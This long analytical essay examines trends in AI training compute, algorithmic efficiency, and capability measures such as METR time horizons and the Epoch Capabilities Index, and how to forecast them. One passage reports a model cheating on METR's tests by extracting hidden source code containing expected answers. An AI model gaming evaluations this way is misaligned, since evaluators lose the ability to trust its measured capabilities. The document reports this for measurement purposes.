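The break around 2010 has the strongest evidence. The growth rate nearly quadrupled, from 0.39 to 1.46 per year, and the 95% intervals for the two doubling times (17 to 29 months and 4 to 9 months) are far apart. Sevilla and colleagues got almost the same result when they moved the break to 2012. The break also has a clear cause, a rapid rise in spending per system after 2010. Before then, compute grew about as fast as Moore's law improved the hardware, so spending per system can hardly have risen.

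The large-scale era is much less certain. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye, then set a matching threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average of models from around the same time. Such a rule would split any single cloud of points into two roughly parallel bands. In their data, 20 of 83 models (24%) lay above the threshold, close to the 22% expected in a normal distribution. They acknowledge that a single trend with a slight slowdown after 2017 is also possible. They favour two trends partly because companies had begun to spend much more, but AlphaGo Zero seems to have been an exception, with an estimated cost of $35 million against $4.6 million for GPT-3.

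Whether there was a later bend depends on which models one counts. For all notable models from 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI found that a single exponential, with growth by a factor of 4.1 a year, had the best BIC. For the ten largest models at each date, a bend around 2018 fit better than a single exponential in every resample, with growth slowing to a factor of 4.2 a year. For the ten largest language models, a bend in mid-2020 fit better in 98% of resamples. Their compute grew about tenfold a year overall since 2017, but only fivefold a year after the bend.

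BIC does not penalize the search for the best bend date, so these results are weaker evidence than they appear. Epoch AI also measured errors on held-out data. Allowing the 2018 bend lowered the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51, while allowing the 2020 bend lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42. The 2018 result also excludes two AlphaGo systems, and including them lowers the estimated growth after the bend to 3.3 times a year. A plausible explanation for the 2020 bend is that language models had started small and by then had caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

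A harder test is to forecast from the data available before GPT-3. Epoch AI calculates that training compute was then growing by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for the largest ones. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 operations, these rates give between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 for December 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25. This estimate falls within the forecast range, but the range spans a factor of 15 after only three and a half years.

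Data are sparsest for the most recent training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to six a year since 2020 (90% interval). The largest run it lists is Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 operations by November 2026. Such a run may exist, but developers of closed models have published little about their compute since early 2025.

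### Splitting the growth into factors

The compute in a training run is the product of four things:

compute = number of chips × speed per chip × training time × share of that speed achieved

Because these factors multiply, their growth rates add. Epoch AI estimated the first three for the largest models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth rate | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 0.52 | 41% |
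| Training time | 1.53 times | 0.43 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 0.34 | 27% |
| All three | 3.65 times | 1.29 | |

A direct fit to training compute gives growth of 4.17 times a year. This differs from the combined growth of the separate factors mainly because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. In a small sample of 22 models, developers also ran their chips closer to full speed over time, which would add roughly another 10% a year.

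The same total also equals spending times operations per dollar. Renting more chips, or renting them for longer, raises spending, while faster chips at the same price raise operations per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Their product is 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute, even though the performance figure covers only the years since 2023.

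Total training compute can follow a straight trend while the growth rates of its parts change. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020, a growth rate of 0.34. In the data since 2018, the rate for training time was 0.43. The combined growth rate of the other factors rose from about 1.00 to 1.27, so total compute grew faster even though training time, one of the main sources of growth, was slowing. The comparison is only suggestive, because the data since 2020 cover only language models, while the data since 2018 include other kinds of models.

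Operations per dollar also rise unevenly. According to Epoch AI, they were almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This factor is itself a small chain of S-curves, but the chain is hard to see in total training compute because spending grows faster.

The next table starts from the current fivefold growth and changes one factor at a time.

| Scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
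|---|---|---|---|
| All factors keep growing | 5.0 times | 5.2 months | 125 times |
| Training time stops growing | 3.6 times | 6.5 months | 46 times |
| Spending grows 70% a year | 2.5 times | 9 months | 16 times |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5 times | 21 months | 3.3 times |

The pace in the last row is almost exactly the pace before 2010. If budgets stopped growing, the deep learning era would look like a temporary surge of spending on top of the older hardware trend.

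The slowdown in the second row would be hard to notice at first. Compute would be below the old trend by a factor of 1.4 after one year and about two after two years. Outside estimates of a single model's compute are often wrong by a factor of two, so the shortfall would take about two years to match the typical error. Developers could also hide it completely by multiplying the number of chips by about 3.5 each year instead of 2.5, which would keep total compute growing fivefold a year without longer runs.

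### Where are the nearest limits?

**Training time.** A developer who trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated technology. Suppose a run must end on a certain date and uses the chips and methods available when it starts. If the run lasts T years, and g is the combined growth rate of chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, the result is proportional to

T × e^(-gT)

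This is largest when the training time T is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so g is ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, the longest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is not strict, because developers can add new chips or methods during a run, but there is little reason to expect training time to keep growing by a factor of 1.4 a year for long.

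Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the cloud companies building most of the data centres expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, which was still too little to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by five of the largest companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once it does, they have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors.

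So far, the leading AI companies have been able to increase their compute faster than the industry because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, their share reaches about 84% after five years. Unlike most of the other sources of growth, this one has a known limit, because their share can't exceed 100%.

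Once their share stops rising, fourfold annual growth would require the whole industry to grow fourfold each year. With performance per dollar improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, investment would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 a year. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. As of late 2026, the companies show no sign of this limit. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

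**Chips and memory.** The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Rental prices for GPUs had risen about 30% by May 2026, which suggests short supply rather than weak demand. AI chips also need fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities, so a memory shortage limits chip sales.

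The supply of AI computing power can still jump. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Google's AI chips sold through its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, because the number of chips rose by about 65% and the average chip became about 20% faster.

OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.6 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If this capacity tripled every year, it would reach about 150 gigawatts by the end of 2029, almost a third of the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI forecasts slower growth. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12 gigawatts would mean capacity multiplying by 2.5 each year.

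Power and construction limits are also the easiest to foresee, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. If the trend continues, the record will reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach only 3.7 million by then. Unless another company opens a larger site, single-site growth will fall behind the trend, and developers will have to spread their largest training runs over several locations.

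### Algorithmic efficiency as another factor

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, a continuous growth rate of 1.79. At that pace, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, this would increase effective compute, the amount the old methods would need for the same performance, 30-fold a year. Algorithms would account for slightly more than half of the combined growth rate.

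Nobody measures this efficiency directly. Epoch AI describes the method as placing many models on one scale of capability, adding estimates of their training compute, and then estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. The software share is roughly what remains after subtracting the compute share, so any error in the compute estimates also affects it.

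Sixfold gains would also shorten the best training time from 8.6 months to 5.7, because g would be 0.30 + 1.79 = 2.09. On trend, training runs would have reached that length in early 2026. Rapid progress in algorithms may therefore already be slowing growth in run length, one of the factors behind training compute.

How fragile this trend is depends on whether past gains came from a few large changes or many small ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, favours a few large changes as the explanation for gains in the core learning algorithm. In 2017 and 2018 the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. In 2022 developers corrected a mistake in how they divided compute between larger models and more training data, a change known as Chinchilla scaling that can happen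 only once.

The Transformer's advantage also grows with compute, so some of the measured progress in algorithms is a result of growth in compute. If that growth stalled, efficiency gains would probably slow too. A forecaster who adds the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency, then flattens only the one for compute, will be too optimistic.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied a later period, after the Transformer had become the standard architecture. They took a published training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes 3.7-fold. The data improved through wider collection and new ways of extracting and filtering text, which looks more like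 many small steps than one breakthrough.

If these two gains multiply, they amount to a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9 times a year, far below sixfold. But the largest models in the experiment used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, so the experiment misses gains that appear only at large scale. It also covers only public methods and the first stage of training, before developers teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions. These limits make it better evidence about the mix of improvements than about their total speed.

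### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave outsiders a rare chance to check their compute estimates. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan adds that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent capability gains.

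The usual trend of fivefold yearly growth from GPT-3 leads to more than 5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026, over 50 times as much as 10^26. A model that used 10^26 operations at that date would imply growth of only about 2.6 times a year since GPT-3. Grok 4 had already used about five times as much a year earlier, so this does not refute the trend for the largest runs. It shows that the largest training run and the most capable model can be different systems, so a curve through the largest runs may not track the most capable models.

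The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov points out in a LessWrong comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded 10^26. Nesov had estimated the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26, partly by working backwards from prices and profit margins. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the estimate of the hardware behind them, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000.

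How much the errors distort an extrapolation depends on whether they change over time. If every estimate is three times too high, the slope is still right, and dates read off the line are wrong by only about eight months. But the errors have probably grown, because companies now publish less. Suppose the estimates were accurate in 2023 and four times too high in 2026. Measured growth of 5 times a year would then correspond to real growth of 3.1 times a year. A forecast for 2029 would be 16 times too high, because the starting level is four times too high and the slope adds another factor of four over the next three years.

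If the trend in capabilities is right, the growth missing from compute must have come from elsewhere. In this example, the estimate for algorithmic efficiency would rise from 6x to about 9.5x a year, and algorithms would account for two thirds of the total growth rate instead of half. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a similar guess of 60% or 80%. Total progress would be the same, but forecasts would depend less on chips and power and more on whether researchers keep finding better methods.

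Choosing the largest models by estimated compute adds another upward bias, because models with overestimated compute are more likely to be chosen. This bias grows as estimates become less certain, which makes the trend appear steeper than it is.

Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research compute goes into work other than the final run. Anthropic's fourfold yearly growth in compute spending is therefore compatible with modest final runs. If money or electricity became scarce, efficiency gains could also slow, after a delay that a chart of final training runs would not show.

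Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and using it avoids having to guess compute. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their loss trends. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Measured capability did not accelerate as much. The faster fall in loss may be the start of a new era, but the evidence for it is less than a year of data from one company.

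Because of the disclosure, backslashN also considers proposals to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters much less promising. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 5 × 10^23 in three years, little more than GPT-3 used in 2020. Nesov replies that a lot depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

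## Did AI capabilities follow one exponential, or did reasoning models start a new curve?

Unlike training compute, which can be counted in arithmetic operations, AI capabilities have no natural unit, so researchers have to choose one. Their choice partly determines whether the same history looks like a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve.

Reasoning models are an obvious candidate for a new technology in that history. They work through intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that lead to a correct result. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. If reasoning started a new S-curve, capability trends should have changed around then.

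### Why test scores always flatten

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Plotted over time, the scores rise from near the floor to near a ceiling set by the test, so a later model can gain at most 2.4 points, however capable it is.

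Item response theory, the standard statistical model of test results, shows how a steady improvement turns into an S-shaped score. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1/(1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

where a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. This is a logistic curve with ability in place of time. If ability rises by the same amount every month, the score on a set of equally hard questions follows an S-curve, although ability never slows down. The same gain in ability lifts a score from 5% to 10%, from 41% to 59%, or from 90% to 95%.

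In this case, the log-odds of the test score p rises steadily. This is the Fisher-Pry transform, ln(p/(1 - p)). For FrontierMath Tier 4, it went from -2.9 to 3.7 in 14 months. At a constant pace, the score would have passed 50% in January 2026. This inflection point is when the models' ability would have matched the difficulty of the questions, and it would have come later on a harder test.

### One scale for many tests

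The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by linking many of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) describes the method, which estimates an ability for every model, and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark, so that the formula above reproduces all the known scores as closely as possible. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale.

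Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 4, and a is 1 for both. A model that scores 90% on the easy benchmark has an ability of 2.2 and should score 14% on the hard one. A later model that scores 86% on the hard benchmark has an ability of 5.8. This is a gain of 3.6 on the index, but the score on the easy benchmark would rise only from 90% to 99.7%, which looks like stagnation.

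Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so a model with 150 points is not 15% better than one with 130. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the index can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie ability to anything outside the tests, but that this also makes the index harder to interpret.

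### From ability to hours

METR's time horizon ties ability to human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Nguyen and Fithian describe the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length, t. For 29% of the 228 tasks there is no valid measurement, so METR uses an expert's value instead.
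2. METR runs each AI model six times on every task, and a program scores the results.
3. For each model, METR fits the curve ln(p/(1 - p)) = α - β × log2(t), where p is the chance of success, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted p is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

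The last step in the procedure explains why the same history can look linear on one chart and exponential on another. If β stays the same, the horizon doubles each time α rises by a fixed amount. The horizon doubled eight times between GPT-4 in March 2023 (about four minutes) and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (about 17 hours). Those doublings are eight equal steps on an ability scale, but on a chart in hours the line stays near zero for two years and then rises steeply.

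Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the connection by estimating the AI models' abilities with a more flexible statistical model. Once rescaled, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. The exponential growth in horizons is therefore a steady gain in ability, expressed in hours.

Whether progress is speeding up also depends on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that such questions require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that AI has no such scale. This is a strong objection to claims about acceleration or inflection points, because stretching the vertical axis unevenly can create or remove both. It matters less for claims that progress has stopped, because if models stopped improving, all of these measures would go flat.

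Even within METR's tasks, equal percentage increases in time horizon are not always equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

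The relationship between ability and task length could change again for tasks longer than those in the current suite, which go up to about 30 hours. If each doubling of task length beyond that point required twice the gain in ability it did before, the horizon's doubling time would also double, even if the models kept improving at the same rate. An S-curve in time horizons could therefore result from how the required ability grows with task length.

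### METR's trend and its revisions

METR's original study, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks and models released since 2019. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. A straight line through the logarithms accounted for 98% of the variation and fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola. METR did not use a logistic curve for its trend. It says that it has seen no sign of a slowdown and that small changes in early data can move a fitted ceiling a lot, which is a problem with early S-curve fits in general.

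The growth rate has since increased. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current fit for models released after 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. That is a sevenfold increase every year. The interval excludes the old figure of about 210 days, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although METR chose the start date after seeing much of the data.

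The table gives the recent measurements that Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
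| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five, is much shorter than the 50% horizon and does not always grow at the same rate. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold.

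The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor would not change the growth rate, but one that grows with task length would. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

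### The longest tasks run out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks, but models soon caught up with those too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls predicting in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a few weeks later. Cotra reports that it solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in the suite that were longer than eight hours. Cotra now considers the January forecast much too conservative, but also calls the suite nearly saturated.

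The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR's tasks limit how high it can be measured. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, so a few successes or failures on them can change the result greatly.

Cheating makes the longest tasks even less informative. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Depending on the scoring rule, the trend in mid-2026 could look like a plateau or a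 dramatic acceleration.

### A sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues challenged METR's exponential in February 2026. They fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that were the best when released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

They fitted the curve to the horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, so the longest horizons affect the fit most. A 50% error for GPT-4 is about two minutes, which adds 4 to the sum of squared errors. A 10% error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about 16 minutes, which adds roughly 260. The shape of the curve near its inflection point therefore depends mainly on a few models from 2025.

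Those models improved slowly for a while. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR then measured 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. From o3 in April to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the horizon rose by 76%, a doubling time of about 266 days. But METR's interval for the last model runs from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so its true horizon could have been lower than o3's measured value or almost four times as high. METR described the result as on trend.

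The logistic curve also had the lowest mean squared error in Ge and colleagues' published comparison, at 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. This was almost bound to happen, because they chose the logistic curve's parameters to minimise this error, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithms. All the errors are also in-sample, meaning that the curves were tested on the same 15 models they were fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

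### Base ability times reasoning

Ge and colleagues also propose a model with two technologies, which is closer to the idea of chained S-curves:

horizon = c1 × base × (1 + c2 × reasoning)

Here base is the ability a model gets from its size, data and ordinary training, reasoning is what it gains from training to reason, and c1 and c2 are constants. Both follow logistic curves over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, growth in base ability was slowing when reasoning models appeared, and gains from reasoning kept total ability growing.

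The timing of the first inflection point is less informative than it looks. Apart from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without reasoning, the last model in the data without reasoning came out on 22 October 2024. The curve for base ability reaches its inflection point within a month of that date, when the direct evidence about base ability ends. Fitted logistic curves often have an inflection point near the end of the data when there is little data near the ceiling.

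Ge and colleagues compare this model with one in which both abilities grow exponentially. The logistic version has an error of 204 and the exponential version an error of 2,875. But when c2 is close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's single exponential, which has an error of only 340, so it can fit at least that well. The large error must come from how they fitted the model, which was by maximising the likelihood of the task results, so it is not evidence against exponential growth.

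The plateau is an assumption of the model, which, like the theorem described earlier, fixes the number of technologies in advance. Because the model includes only two technologies, both logistic, it could not have forecast endless growth from any data.

### How the forecasts fared

Interpolating between o3's 92 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4's 110 minutes in July gives a horizon of about 103 minutes at the inflection point in early June. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the simple sigmoid implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. METR had already published higher estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 before the paper came out on 9 February 2026, but their confidence intervals still included three and a half hours. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview start above it, at 5.3 and 8.5 hours. METR had enlarged its task suite in the meantime,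 which shifts the estimates somewhat, but not enough to explain the fivefold difference between Mythos Preview and the ceiling.

The two-technology model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's level, it would have been about 5.6 hours on that date. Opus 4.6 was at twice that level in February, and even the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview in April was above 5.6 hours. Both forecasts were therefore too low, so the early evidence went against the plateau and the old seven-month exponential.

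The model also implies that the horizon can never rise much above 20 hours. At the reasoning inflection point in June 2026, reasoning is at half its ceiling and base ability is past half of its own. Each factor can therefore at most double, so the horizon can at most quadruple from the roughly 5 hours forecast for that date. A reliable measurement well above 20 hours would rule out the fitted curve. Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours is close to the limit, but the true value could be anywhere from 8.5 to 55 hours.

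Later results show no plateau on tasks that a program can score. In an evaluation published in November, METR (2026) calls Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. METR based this judgement mainly on a test in which models speed up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic, so it does not depend on the saturated task suite. But METR gives no time horizon that could be plotted on either curve.

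These misses do not refute the main argument of Ge and colleagues, who write that they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They even call continued exponential growth plausible. The conference version has the same aim, but its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, is a much stronger claim. Their own curves are good evidence of the fragility, since one was out of date within weeks.

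### Separate lines for reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used held-out data to test for a break in the trend. It fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures, using AI models from 2023 onward for its baseline trend. It used the expanding-window test described earlier to compare the curves' forecasts. Its main criterion, chosen in advance, was forecast error over the next six months.

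| Measure | What it covers | First forecast uses data up to | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Two lines |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% horizon | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Two lines |
| Combined mathematics index | Competition and research-level problems | September 2024 | Two lines |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | One line |

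"Two lines" means one straight trend for reasoning models and another for all other models. On the first three measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then followed a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. For METR's horizon, the doubling time was therefore about a half to a third as long.

Epoch AI checked whether the result depended on how it prepared the data. Counting only record-breaking models can make progress look faster when companies release models more often, so it also ran versions that used only the main numbered releases and others that used a value for every day. The broad conclusion held each time. Epoch AI also tested whether the ranking of the curves changed when it left out single observations or blocks of data. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well as the two lines, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

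Even the held-out data calls for caution, because Epoch AI chose to test a split between reasoning and other models in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have done well. No reasoning models existed before September 2024, so there was nothing to fit a second line to, and the 19 months from then until the report contain only three non-overlapping six-month periods. The three measures that show a break also cover similar skills, so they are not independent evidence for it.

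The exact cause is uncertain too, because within a few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, let models use more compute on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as a label for all three changes. Each could stop producing gains at a different time, but forecasters cannot use the trend lines to separate their effects.

WeirdML may be an informative exception. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. We would expect this exception if the new training methods mainly help with the skills developers train for. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change of slope.

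### Tasks that no program can score

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. The measures that show a break in the trend mostly test those fields. METR had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored much lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading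 philosophical arguments.

A model can be bad at designing evaluations and still be improving quickly, and one round of results is not enough to measure how quickly.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares growth over time, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, time horizons that others had extrapolated from the ECI were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations. Four months at one company is a short record, and the comparison uses estimated rather than measured METR horizons for the newest models. Even so, these results are a good reason not to treat the steep trend on checkable tasks as the growth rate of useful work in general.

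### What the break says about a ceiling

The break supports the view that reasoning models brought a new source of growth, at least in programming and mathematics. The change roughly coincided with their arrival, appears on several measures, and has a plausible mechanism. On three of Epoch AI's four measures, two separate trends predicted later models better than one straight trend from 2023 onward. But the new source may be early in its own S-curve or already near the middle, and Epoch AI's comparison cannot show which.

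None of the eight curves Epoch AI tested levels off. One is a straight line, and five are forms of growth that speed up. The other two, the two-line model and a line with a possible bend, could have shown a slowdown, but even they would continue upwards at a constant slope. Epoch AI did not test a logistic curve, so the two-line model's good performance is not evidence against the plateau that Ge and colleagues assumed.

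A return to the old pace would be hard to detect. If the doubling time went from 129 days back to 210, the horizon would fall short of the fast trend by a factor of 1.5 after six months and 2.1 after a year. Both gaps are smaller than the interval for Mythos Preview alone, which spans a factor of more than six. Measuring several models on longer tasks would narrow the uncertainty, but only if the new tasks are as hard for their length as the old ones.

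Evidence about inputs might give earlier warning of a slowdown. Suppose a developer raises the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 50-fold on top of any growth in total training compute, but the share can only double once more. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow little faster than the total, so sustaining the recent pace of gains would require better methods or another new technology. Developers publish little about this share, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the one-off increase has already been used.

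## How can one forecast when the shape of the curve is uncertain?

A forecaster who cannot tell whether reasoning models are early or late in their S-curve may still need a numerical estimate for the next two years. They can extend the trend with error bands, use the trend's age to estimate how long it will last, model the inputs that drive it, or assign probabilities to several possible curves. The last method works best when it draws on the other three.

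### Error bands that widen with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far an extrapolated cost trend is likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, so each year's shock shifts all later values. A forecaster who estimates the growth rate from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead then has a typical error, in natural logarithms, of

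K × square root of (τ + τ²/m)

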